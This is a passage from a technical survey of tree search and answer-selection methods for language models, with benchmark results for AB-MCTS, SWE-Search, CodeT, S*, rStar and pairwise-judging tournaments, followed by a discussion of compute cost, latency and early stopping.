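| Spooky Author Identification | lower | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Random Acts of Pizza | higher | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

A different one of the three simple methods was best in each competition. AB-MCTS-M matched or beat the best one except on Nomad2018, where it was 0.001 worse. This supports using an adaptive method, since nobody knows in advance whether a task needs more new attempts or more revisions. But with only one run per competition, some of these differences may be luck.

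Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, tested the selection rules separately from the quality of the revisions. They built 5,001 trees of program repairs in advance, each containing at least one working program, and counted the revisions each method tried before finding one. AB-MCTS needed 14.59 revisions on average, and REx, an earlier method that also uses Thompson sampling, needed 14.92. Choosing at random took 16.54, and always continuing from the program that passed the most tests took 17.01.

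AB-MCTS needed 12% fewer revisions than random choice, but only about 5% fewer output tokens. The test probably understates the value of AB-MCTS, because each program had at most three revisions and the method could not widen the tree further.

Sharony and colleagues got a larger improvement by using more information than the test score. Their method, CodeTriage, trains a small language model to read the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and a short description of a proposed edit. It predicts how many revisions it will take to reach a working program through that edit. The search then ranks the proposed edits by

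s = (1/b) · Σ F(m), summed over m from 1 to b,

where b is the number of revisions that the depth limit still allows and F(m) is the predicted probability of reaching a working program within m revisions. Suppose b is 3 and one edit has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. Its score is 0.43. An edit with probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.7 is more likely to succeed eventually, but it scores only 0.27 because it would take longer.

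CodeTriage needed 11.54 revisions on average. On a separate set of trees, removing all the text from its input raised the average from 11.80 to 17.14, so most of the benefit came from the text about the failure and the proposed edit. The advantage was much smaller when Sharony and colleagues used eleven other models to write the repairs. With up to 16 revisions, CodeTriage fixed 84.8% of programs, compared with 83.8% for both REx and AB-MCTS. The first revision fixed 49%, which left fewer programs that a better search order could help fix.

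### Several models in one tree

AB-MCTS can also choose which language model writes the next solution. Inoue and colleagues tested a version in which each node has one GEN node per model, and Thompson sampling chooses among these GEN nodes and the existing solutions. A model whose solutions score well is called more often later, and any model can revise another's solutions.

Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports results on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, with 250 calls per puzzle. Repeated sampling with o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles, while AB-MCTS with the same model did so for 27.5%. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised the figure to just over 30%. In one case, o4-mini wrote a wrong program, and the other two models built on it to find a correct one that no model had found alone.

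These figures measure coverage. When the system had to submit two answers per puzzle, the three-model version solved only 19.2%. The experiment didn't include repeated sampling divided among the three models, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sharing a tree. With 120 puzzles, the gain from 27.5% to just over 30% is only a few more puzzles solved.

### SWE-Search: a software agent

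Fixing a bug in a large project takes many actions, such as finding the right file, planning a change, editing the code and running tests. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) builds a search tree for an agent that does this work. Each node holds the state of the project and the agent's work so far, which may not yet include a complete repair, and each edge is one action. The software can restore any earlier state, so the agent can go back and try a different action.

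A language model, used as the value model, reads the whole history up to a node and gives the node a value and a written explanation. If the search returns to the parent node, the agent sees this explanation before choosing another action. Without it, the agent often repeated nearly the same action. In one example, the agent edited the code and stopped when its tests passed. The value model gave this a low score, with an explanation that described cases the tests didn't cover. On the second try, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then fixed the bug.

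The selection rule is the UCT score plus

α · e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ · √d,

where d is the depth of the node, and α, β and γ are constants. The first term encourages the search to try different approaches near the root, and the second discourages it from going too deep. The search also abandons a branch after several low scores in a row.

Antoniades and colleagues compared the agent with and without search on the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite.

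| Model | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 4.1 |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 23%, but it divides each gain by the score with search. The usual method, dividing by the score without search, gives about 30%. The paper also gives a second figure for Llama with search, 21.0%, which would make the gain larger. Some of the improvement may come from extra computation rather than the tree, because the agent without search made one attempt per bug, while the search could run for 100 iterations.

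### Machine-learning and scientific code

Agents that write machine-learning code can measure each program's performance on validation data, which gives the search a more detailed score than pass or fail. But these agents differ in their models, prompts and tools as well as their search methods, so a better final score doesn't show that the search caused the improvement.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, varied such an agent's search policy and its operators separately. The search policy was greedy, Monte Carlo tree search or evolutionary. The operators turn one program into another, for example by fixing an error or trying an improvement. The best combination won a Kaggle medal in 47.7% of attempts on MLE-bench lite, compared with 39.6% for the previous best system. Toledo and colleagues concluded that the search policy and operators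 have to suit each other.

A more advanced search seems to add little if the operators are weak. According to *ScienceFlow* (2026), tree search and evolutionary search brought only marginal benefits when they used the operators of AIDE, an earlier agent. The choice of model also matters. In tests for *MARS* (2026), replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro raised the medal rate of Toledo and colleagues' agent, AIRA-dojo, from 20.0% to 31.1%.

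Results from a benchmark of machine-learning research problems are mixed. In the first version, *FML-bench* (2025), agents that explored a wider range of ideas tended to do better on its eight problems. In the later version, *FML-bench* (2026), a very simple agent called Autoresearch matched The AI Scientist v2, which uses best-first tree search, and both did much better than the other four agents. Autoresearch keeps a change only if it improves the validation score, and never returns to a rejected version. A single chain of revisions may be enough when most programs can still be improved, because there is then little need to go back.

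The gains from running an agent for longer can also be small. In *AIRA_2* (2026), an agent with several new features reached an average percentile rank of 81.5% in 30 Kaggle competitions after 24 hours, compared with 72.7% for the strongest earlier system. Another 48 hours raised the agent's average only to 83.1%.

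## Choosing the final answer

By the end of a search, the tree may hold dozens of complete solutions, and the system has to return one of them. This decision differs from choosing which branch to search next, although papers often blur the two because both can use the same scores. The search can recover from a bad branch, since the low score it gets there steers later iterations away, and the exploration bonus in UCT and PUCT sometimes favors rarely visited branches. The system makes the final choice only once, and no later iteration can use the result, so that choice should leave out the bonus.

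The search and the final choice can use different scorers. A fast value model can guide the search through hundreds of partial solutions, and a slow, careful judge can then compare the last ten candidates. Using one scorer for both makes the final choice harder, because most of the surviving candidates already have high scores from it. Feng and colleagues found that on GSM8K and Game24, combining many answers helped tree search less than it helped independent sampling. They suggest that the search had already used most of the information from the value and reward models, and that it produced less varied answers than independent sampling.

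### Rules for returning a candidate

Most systems use one of six rules:

- *Highest reward* returns the candidate with the best score from the reward model.
- *Most visited path* starts at the root and follows the most visited step at each level.
- *Highest mean value* also starts at the root, but follows the step with the highest average score.
- *Majority vote* returns the most common final answer.
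- *Reward-weighted vote* adds up the rewards of all candidates with the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total.
- *First to pass all tests* stops the search at the first program that passes every visible test, and returns it.

Following the most visited path, following the path with the highest mean value, and picking the candidate with the highest reward can each give a different answer. Suppose the tree has three first steps. Step A has 30 visits, a mean value of 0.70 and a best candidate scoring 0.85. Step B has four visits, a mean value of 0.75 and a best candidate scoring 0.80. Step C has six visits, a mean value of 0.30 and a best candidate scoring 0.95. The most visited path starts with A, the path with the highest mean value starts with B, and the candidate with the highest reward is under C.

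Visit counts are most reliable near the root. After 32 iterations in a tree eight levels deep, many of the lowest nodes have only one or two visits, so the last few steps of a path chosen by visit count may be close to arbitrary.

For the other rules, let a_j be the final answer of candidate j and r_j its reward. The notation 1[a_j = f] is 1 if candidate j gives the answer f, and 0 otherwise. If the rewards come from a process reward model, the system must first combine each candidate's step scores into one number.

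- Majority vote returns the answer f that maximises Σ_j 1[a_j = f].
- Reward-weighted vote returns the answer f that maximises Σ_j r_j · 1[a_j = f].
- Highest reward returns a_k, where k is the candidate with the largest r_k.

Here is a made-up example with six candidates:

| Answer | Rewards | Votes | Highest reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 3 | 0.55 | 1.50 |
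| 15 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 18 | 0.80, 0.78 | 2 | 0.80 | 1.58 |

Majority vote returns 12, highest reward returns 15, and the reward-weighted vote returns 18. Which method picks the correct answer depends on the kinds of mistakes the language model and the reward model make.

Majority vote doesn't use the reward model, so that model's errors don't affect the choice. It relies on the policy model reaching the correct answer more often than any single wrong one.

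Choosing the solution with the highest reward requires a reward model that rarely overrates wrong solutions, because one large overestimate can decide the result. Suppose correct solutions should score 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.15. A wrong candidate outscores a correct one only about 8% of the time. But the highest score among 50 wrong candidates averages about 0.84, so a single correct candidate loses to at least one of them more often than not.

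The reward-weighted vote can tolerate larger reward errors if they differ between candidates with the same answer, because they partly cancel in the sum. They don't cancel if both solutions that reach 18 contain the same plausible mistake and the reward model overrates both. Adding a constant to every reward can also change the result. If 0.1 is added to each reward in the table, 12 gets a total of 1.80 and 18 gets 1.78, so the vote switches to 12. A large enough constant always turns the reward-weighted vote into a majority vote. A candidate with a negative reward lowers the total for its own answer.

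Weighting the votes can help a great deal if the reward model is reasonably good. Feng and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted votes on independent samples from their fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, using the same number of tokens for each. Weighting raised accuracy from 46.8% to 52.3% on GSM8K, from 61.1% to 83.2% on the logic puzzles, and from 14.6% to 50.6% on Game24. The policy model solves only about one Game24 problem in eight on a single try, so the correct answer is rarely the most common one.

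### Votes from one tree

Majority voting works best when candidates make their mistakes independently. Candidates from one tree often share their first few steps, and if one of those steps is wrong, every candidate that continues from it starts with the same error.

Suppose the first step of a solution is right 60% of the time, a right first step always leads to the correct answer, and a wrong one always leads to the same wrong answer. The majority of nine independent solutions is then correct 73% of the time. If the nine solutions come from three independent first steps with three endings each, they amount to only three independent votes, and the majority is correct 65% of the time. If all nine share one first step, the majority is correct 60% of the time, the same as a single solution.

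The search also influences how many votes each answer gets. It returns more often to branches that score well, so an overrated branch tends to produce more candidates. The reward model's errors therefore affect a majority vote over the tree, even though the vote doesn't use rewards. A reward-weighted vote counts these errors twice, once in the number of candidates and again in their weights.

Feng and colleagues measured the effect of restricting samples to a tree. They combined ten solutions to each Game24 problem, drawing every step from the tree's fixed list of sampled steps. Accuracy was 38.8% with six steps per node and 48.3% with either 20 or 50, compared with 52.9% for ten freely sampled solutions. They also note that repeated searches of one tree become less diverse, because the statistics from earlier searches influence later ones. Sampling new steps for each search restores some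 diversity, but the system then cannot reuse the old tree.

### Agreement with a second model

A second model can help to find shared mistakes if it tends to make different ones. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, tried this with a system called rStar. A small language model first runs a tree search with 32 rollouts. Its possible moves include writing one step, finishing the whole solution, answering a smaller question, answering that question again, and rephrasing the problem. The team couldn't find a single score that reliably picked the correct solution from the tree, so rStar keeps all the complete ones and checks them as follows:

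1. Cut each solution at a random point between 20% and 80% of its steps.
2. Give the first part to a second model and have it finish the solution.
3. Keep the candidate if the second model reaches the same final answer.
4. Among the candidates that remain, return the one with the highest product of its reward from the search and the confidence in its final answer.

One of the paper's examples is to find the product abc, given that a + b = 8, b + c = −3 and a + c = −5. The original solution correctly finds a = 3, b = 5 and c = −8, so the product is −120. One completion by the second model reaches the same answer. Another calculates −3 − 5 as −2 and ends with −30, which would count against a correct candidate. If the first part of a solution already contains a mistake, the second model may build on it and reach the same wrong answer, which would count in favor of an incorrect candidate.

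Qi and colleagues compared this selection method with a majority vote over the same trees, using Phi3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) as the second model. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model that ran the search | Single solution | Majority vote over the tree | Agreement with Phi3-mini | Difference from vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 12.5% | 27.2% | 63.9% | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.5% | 64.6% | 81.9% | 17.3 |
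| LLaMA3-8B | 47.2% | 74.4% | 85.5% | 11.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 74.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% | 2.4 |
| Phi3-mini | 83.5% | 90.4% | 90.7% | 0.2 |

The gain from having Phi3-mini check the candidates is largest for the weakest models, but Phi3-mini alone solves 83.5% of these problems. It is much more capable than LLaMA2-7B, so when it checks that model's work, it may often be solving the problem rather than checking a solution. The gain almost disappeared when Phi3-mini checked its own candidates. In another test, different models checked candidates from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy was 88.8% when LLaMA3-8B-Instruct checked its own candidates, barely above the vote, and 92.6% when GPT-4 checked them.

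The gains were smaller on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. They ranged from 0.1 points for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to 5.7 for LLaMA2-7B. A second model will often agree by chance when there are only two possible answers.

rStar's selection method also works without a tree. When Qi and colleagues applied it to 128 independent solutions from LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K was 85.1%, compared with 67.6% for a majority vote. Using the method with tree search added only half a point, so most of rStar's advantage over majority voting with this model came from the selection method.

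### Programs that pass every visible test

Returning the first program that passes the visible tests is safe only if wrong programs rarely pass them. CodeContests problems have an average of two visible tests and 202 hidden ones, according to the S* paper (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). With so few visible tests, many wrong programs pass, and the system has to choose among programs with identical test results.

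The problem is most obvious when a system generates a huge number of programs. *AlphaCode*, a 2022 system for programming contests, drew up to a million samples per problem. The visible tests removed about 99% of them, which could still leave tens of thousands. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes how the system reduced these to ten submissions:

1. A separately trained model writes new test inputs, without expected outputs.
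2. The system runs every remaining program on these inputs.
3. It puts programs that give the same outputs into one group.
4. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest.

Grouping programs by their outputs on generated inputs avoids wasting submissions on programs that look different but do the same thing. Starting with the largest group is a majority vote on behaviour, and relies on correct programs agreeing while wrong ones fail in different ways. The inputs don't have to be valid for the problem, as long as they make programs that behave differently give different outputs.

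The table shows the share of validation problems solved with ten submissions. Both models used the visible tests with and without grouping.

| Samples per problem | 1B model, no grouping | 1B model, grouping | 41B model, no grouping | 41B model, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.4% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 21.0% |
| 10,000 | 17.3% | 18.0% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 21.5% | 24.1% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
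| 1,000,000 | 24.2% | 28.4% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

For the smaller model, grouping helped more as the number of samples grew. With 100,000 samples, it raised the larger model's result on the test problems from 27.7% to 29.6%. These figures don't measure how well grouping picks a single program, because some of the gain comes from making the ten submissions different from one another.

### Agreement between programs and tests

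Grouping by outputs gives no information about which outputs are right. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, added that information by having the same model write both the programs and complete tests, including the expected outputs. Their method puts programs that pass exactly the same tests into one group and scores each group S as

f(S) = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass).

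For example, if two programs pass the same three tests, their group scores 6. A single program that passes a different set of four tests scores 4. The system returns any program from the highest-scoring group.

Multiplying the two factors can select the correct group when one factor alone would not. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to detect whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Six programs only checked whether there was any withdrawal, yet they passed 255 generated tests. The correct group passed 248 but contained 79 programs, so its product was much larger. In another problem, which is to check whether a string's length is a prime number, the product favored the wrong group. Twenty programs that counted 1 as prime passed 205 tests, while nine correct programs passed 222. Ranking by the number of tests alone would have selected the correct group.

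Chen and colleagues compared the rules on HumanEval using 100 programs per problem from two Codex models:

| Rule | code-cushman-001 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Single program | 33.5% | 47.0% |
| Largest group with the same outputs, as in AlphaCode | 39.6% | 55.1% |
| Largest group passing the same tests | 41.2% | 55.9% |
| Most generated tests passed | 29.9% | 58.4% |
| Programs × tests (CodeT) | 44.5% | 65.8% |

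For the weaker model, choosing a program only by how many tests it passed was worse than taking one without selection, but the same tests were useful when combined with group size. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker result for grouping by outputs to trivial programs, such as those that always return 0. Such programs can form a large group but rarely pass many generated tests.

CodeT assumes that programs and tests are drawn independently, and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike. Both assumptions fail when the same misreading of the problem appears in many programs and tests. On MBPP, InCoder-6B's accuracy rose from 34.4% with its own tests to 50.3% with tests from a stronger model, code-davinci-002.

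These gains came without any visible tests. Chen and colleagues also tested CodeT on programs that had already passed a visible example, which is closer to the situation at the end of a search. On introductory APPS problems, a single program from code-davinci-002 was correct 29.3% of the time. Filtering with the visible test raised this to 43.6%, and adding CodeT raised it to 49.6%. On competition-level APPS problems, CodeT improved the filtered result only from 7.0% to 7.9%. On CodeContests, CodeT lowered the result from 9.9% to 9.6%, which the team blames on poor generated tests.

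Generating tests also takes more compute on harder problems. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allowed CodeT up to 500 generated tests per problem on HumanEval+, but only 100 on LiveCodeBench because the problems and solutions there are longer. But in CodeT's original experiments, ten tests per problem were enough to raise code-davinci-002's HumanEval accuracy from 47.0% to 56.5%.

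### Inputs on which the candidates differ

Many generated tests are useless for choosing between two programs because both give the same output. S* instead asks a language model for inputs that should make the outputs differ. For example, two programs might be meant to find the largest number in a list, with one starting its running maximum at 0 and the other starting at the first number in the list. Both return the same answer for every list that contains a positive number, but for [−3, −1] the first returns 0 and the second returns −1. A model that sees these outputs can easily tell that −1 is right, even if it would have missed the mistake in the code.

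S* groups the programs by their outputs on a set of generated inputs. For each pair of groups, it takes one program from each and runs both on new inputs generated for that pair. A language model compares the outputs and chooses the better program. The group with the most wins supplies the final answer. AdverMCTS, described earlier, uses a similar idea during the search, whereas S* uses it only after all the candidates are finished.

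Li and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among eight programs on LiveCodeBench. All four began by filtering with the visible tests.

| Way of choosing | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among those that pass | 42.3% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 64.3% | 53.8% |
| Most generated tests passed | 42.3% | 57.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 55.3% |
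| Model compares the code | 42.3% | 55.5% | 56.3% | 68.6% | 55.7% |
| S* selection | 44.5% | 58.3% | 57.3% | 69.7% | 57.5% |

S* selection scored 3.6 points higher than random choice and 1.8 points higher than selection by a model that read the code without running it. The individual results for generated tests average 55.3%, but the paper reports an average of 53.1% and concludes that the tests didn't help. The experiments ran only once, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

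The paper's main results show much larger gains because they also include two rounds of debugging and 16 programs per problem. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the full system raised accuracy from 69.1% to 85.7%, compared with 75.8% for grouping 16 programs by their outputs. On CodeContests with o1-mini, the system returned a correct program for 48.5% of the problems, although at least one candidate was correct for 58.2%.

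SkyCoder is a variant of S* that works without visible tests. According to *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026), it compares every pair of programs on generated inputs and adds a point to both scores whenever their outputs match. This is closer to majority voting than to the original S*. A program gets points for agreeing with others on some inputs even if it differs on the rest, but if most programs share a mistake, SkyCoder will still choose a program that makes it.

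### Pairwise judging and tournaments

Some candidates, such as long agent runs that may consist of hundreds of commands and edits, have neither a short answer to count nor outputs that are easy to compare. A language model can then compare two candidates at a time, but it often gives them equal scores. Comparing every pair of N candidates also takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, or 190 for 20 candidates.

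*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) addresses both problems. The usual judge writes one score, such as 5 out of 5, and the system discards the probabilities the judge gave to other scores. Suppose the judge gives one candidate a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another 90% and 10%. Both get a 5 if the system takes the most likely score, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.6 and 4.9.

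LLM-as-a-Verifier uses this average, and also averages over several criteria and repeated evaluations:

R = (1 / CK) · Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(g) · φ(g).

Here C is the number of criteria, K is the number of evaluations for each, p(g) is the probability of score g in that evaluation, and φ(g) is its numerical value. The team tested the three parts of the formula on pairs of agent runs from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One run in each pair had succeeded and the other had failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge:

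- Using 20 score levels instead of one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.
- Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%.
- Scoring three criteria separately gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2–76.4% for any one of them. The criteria were whether the run met the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs were free of errors.

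Most of the improvement from repeated evaluation came from the first few repeats, probably because repetition can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. A conventional judge gave equal scores to 26.7% of the pairs, and averaging 16 evaluations reduced this to 5.5%. A single evaluation with the finer scores produced no ties and was about as accurate as the average of those 16.

In one example, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The correct run compared the new query with the original on the real database, while the failed run used an altered copy. In 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, the conventional judge preferred the correct run 12 times and scored the two equally 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would give about 56 correct choices. Averaging the probabilities on the same scale gave 69 correct choices, and using 20 levels gave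 77. With 20 levels, however, the failed run scored higher in the other 23 evaluations, which never happened with the conventional judge.

Some commercial models don't provide token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs in a pair, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the analysis and supply the scores. With one evaluation per pair, this method ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

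To avoid comparing every pair, the system runs a tournament:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Every candidate appears once in the first position of the prompt and once in the second, which offsets any preference the judge has for one position.
2. Choose the k candidates with the best results as *pivots*.
3. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with each other.
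4. Return the candidate with the highest average result.

Each comparison gives a probability instead of a win or loss, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one. With R rescaled to between 0 and 1, the probability that A is better than B is 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)). For N candidates and k pivots, the tournament needs at most N + k(N − k) + k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 74 for 20 candidates and three pivots.

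The table compares tournaments on Terminal-Bench V2 with 20 runs per task. Comparison counts are totals for the whole benchmark. V1 is an earlier pairwise judging method.

| Method | Comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | – | 52.6% |
| V1, smallest budget | 1,400 | 64.6% |
| V1, best result | 7,000 | 65.9% |
| One pivot | 2,570 | 65.8% |
| Three pivots | 4,723 | 66.2% |
| Nine pivots | 9,630 | 67.1% |
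| Every pair | 13,111 | 67.4% |

Using one pivot adds 13.2 points over a single run. Comparing every pair adds only another 1.6 points and takes five times as many comparisons.

The gains were smaller when the agents were already strong. On Terminal-Bench V2, Kwok and colleagues raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five GPT-5.5 runs per task. At least one run succeeded on 92.1% of tasks, so the method achieved about 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the method chose among three repairs per issue, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, and solved 78.2% of issues. The three models averaged 76.1%, and Claude alone solved 76.8%. At least one of the three repairs was correct for 84.4% of issues.

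These candidates all came from independent runs. A tournament among candidates from one tree may be harder to judge, because solutions that share a beginning differ only in their later steps. If the shared part contains a mistake, both solutions may be wrong, so comparing them can't identify a correct one.

### Which rule suits which task

| Rule | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | a scorer that rarely overrates wrong candidates | correct solutions are rare, or answers are hard to compare |
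| Most visited path | many visits to each important step | long searches in trees of reasoning steps |
| Highest mean value | similar, fairly large visit counts | comparing a few well-explored steps |
| Majority vote | answers that can be matched, and varied candidates | the policy model is usually right and no good scorer exists |
| Reward-weighted vote | matching answers and rewards on a sensible scale | the scorer is useful but makes scattered errors |
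| First to pass all tests | thorough visible tests | saving computation matters and false passes are rare |
| Largest group by outputs (AlphaCode) | extra test inputs, without expected outputs | many programs pass, especially if several submissions are allowed |
| Programs × tests (CodeT) | generated tests that are mostly right | short functions with outputs that are easy to predict |
| Inputs that separate programs (S*) | a model that can write such inputs and judge the outputs | only a few groups of programs remain |
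| Agreement with a second model (rStar) | a capable model that makes different mistakes | short answers and no trained reward model |
| Pairwise tournament (LLM-as-a-Verifier) | a good judge, its score probabilities and many model calls | a small number of long, expensive candidates |

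## Setting the budget: cost, parallel search and stopping

The experiments so far measured their budgets in tokens, model calls, programs or search iterations. These units are hard to compare, and none shows how long a user waits for an answer.

### What a search costs

Wei and colleagues propose a common estimate in floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that a processor carries out:

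C ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_eval · T_eval + C_verify.

P is a model's number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens it processes. The subscript "eval" marks the scorer, and C_verify is the compute needed to run tests or a proof checker. The factor of 2 is there because each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token.

A 7-billion-parameter policy model uses 2 × 7 billion × 10,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write 10,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter scorer reading the same tokens uses another 1.4 × 10^14. Counting only candidates, or only the tokens the policy model writes, therefore leaves out half the operations. With a 72-billion-parameter scorer, it would leave out about 91%.

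Wei and colleagues found that many papers don't report how many tokens the scorer read, so nobody can work out the total. They recommend using roughly 20–30% of the computation for evaluation. At 25%, a scorer that reads each token once would have a third as many parameters as the policy model, or about 2.3 billion in this example.

The scorer can also process far more tokens than the policy model generates. If a solution has eight steps of 25 tokens each, and the scorer starts from the beginning after every step, it processes 25 + 50 + … + 200 = 900 tokens to score a 200-token solution.

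*Prefix caching* avoids most of this repetition. A language model computes intermediate results for every token it processes and uses them again for every later token. The software can store these results in a KV cache and share them between branches that begin with the same text. For example, when a search samples six 50-token steps after 500 tokens of shared text, the policy model generates 300 tokens. Caching lets it process the shared text once instead of six times, which reduces the tokens processed for that text from 3,000 to 500.

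The saving in time is usually smaller, because a model can process many input tokens at once but must generate output tokens one at a time. *RKSC* (2026) measured this with Qwen2.5-7B and a batch of eight. Sharing 128 or 256 tokens did not speed up generation, while sharing 512 made it 1.13 times as fast and sharing 1,024 made it 1.45 times as fast.

Caching also means that two searches with the same number of operations can take different amounts of time. *ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared beam search with REBASE, which gives more continuations to partial solutions with higher scores. At a width of 256, the two used similar numbers of model calls and operations, but REBASE took much longer. Its branches were more varied, so they shared less text and needed a larger cache. Moving that cache in and out of the processor takes time that the formula doesn't count. The ETS method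 drops branches that nearly duplicate others, which made the cache 1.8 times smaller and raised throughput to 1.4 times that of REBASE with little loss of accuracy.

### Why tree search is slow

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) distinguishes between total tokens, which measure computation, and sequential tokens, which must be generated one after another and so set the minimum waiting time. Thirty-two independent solutions of 300 tokens each take 9,600 total tokens but only 300 sequential ones. A tree search that generates the same 9,600 tokens over 32 iterations may need all of them in sequence, because each iteration chooses its branch using scores from earlier ones. At 50 tokens per second, the independent solutions take six seconds if the hardware can run them all at once, while a fully sequential tree search takes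 more than three minutes.

Beam search is partly parallel, but at every level it has to wait for the longest step to finish before it can compare scores. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured this wait with a 3-billion-parameter model and beams of four and eight. The median share of time spent waiting was about 20–55%, and it was higher on harder problems.

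One remedy is speculation, which means extending a partial solution before the competing ones have been scored. This made a lightly loaded server faster, but it roughly doubled the number of partial solutions in progress and required two to three times as many scorer calls. With more than eight requests at once, it was therefore slower than waiting for the scores. Jeong and colleagues reduced the waste by dropping partial solutions as soon as they could no longer be selected, computing shared text only once, and scoring steps in larger batches.

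Independent sampling can save time by not waiting for every solution. Agarwal and colleagues describe a rule that starts N solutions, stops when the first k are finished, and takes a majority vote among those k. Whether this is safe depends on the model. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right in 61% of its shorter solutions and 48% of its longer ones, but Qwen3-32B was right in 22% of its shorter ones and 45% of its longer ones.

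### Parallel iterations and early stopping

*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines four techniques to make tree search faster on a busy server. In the paper, "rollout" means a whole search iteration that ends in a complete solution.

**Counting unfinished iterations.** If several iterations start together, they all see the same statistics and choose the same branch. Kim and colleagues avoid this by adding unfinished iterations to the visit counts in PUCT:

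Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √( N(s) + O(s) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) + O(s, a) ).

O(s, a) is the number of iterations that have taken step a from node s but have not yet returned a score, and O(s) is the number that have passed through s. In the earlier example with three first steps, plain PUCT would send five simultaneous iterations to the second step. With the new rule, each iteration sent to the second step lowers that step's bonus, which falls from 0.30 to 0.14 after four iterations, so the fifth goes to the first step.

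Running iterations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The speedup is less than proportional to the number of parallel iterations, because a new tree has few branches to work on.

**Stopping on success.** The search ends as soon as a solution's score reaches a threshold. This saves a lot of time on easy problems, but hard problems, where no solution scores that high, still use the whole budget and take the longest.

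**Stopping when no leaf can reach the threshold.** Kim and colleagues score a solution by multiplying its step scores, each at most 1, so adding steps can't raise the product. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and a leaf's steps score 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Their product is 0.24, so no continuation can reach 0.3. If this is true of every leaf, further search can't succeed.

This guarantee requires that a complete solution can't score higher than the leaf it grew from. The product and the minimum meet this condition, but the mean, the sum and the last score do not. For example, two steps that score 0.2 each have a mean of 0.2, and a third step that scores 0.9 raises it to 0.43. The search must also expand only leaves. AB-MCTS can add a new child to an older node, so it could still find a good branch when no current leaf can lead to one. Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to scores, so the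 search may miss a correct solution that the scorer underrates.

The strict rule stopped the search on only about 5% of problems in Math500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Kim and colleagues therefore relaxed it to ignore branches whose first step scored poorly, since these seldom reach the threshold later. The relaxed rule stops more searches, but it has no guarantee.

When one search stops, the scheduler gives its share of the hardware to other searches. It prioritises searches that have been running for a long time and those whose best score is above 90% of the threshold. A new search runs one iteration at a time until it has collected some statistics.

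Kim and colleagues tested the system on four H100 processors, two for the policy model and two for a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. The policy model was either Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the problems came from Math500 and AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. Compared with serial tree search, the full system reduced 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish, by a factor of up to 2.83.

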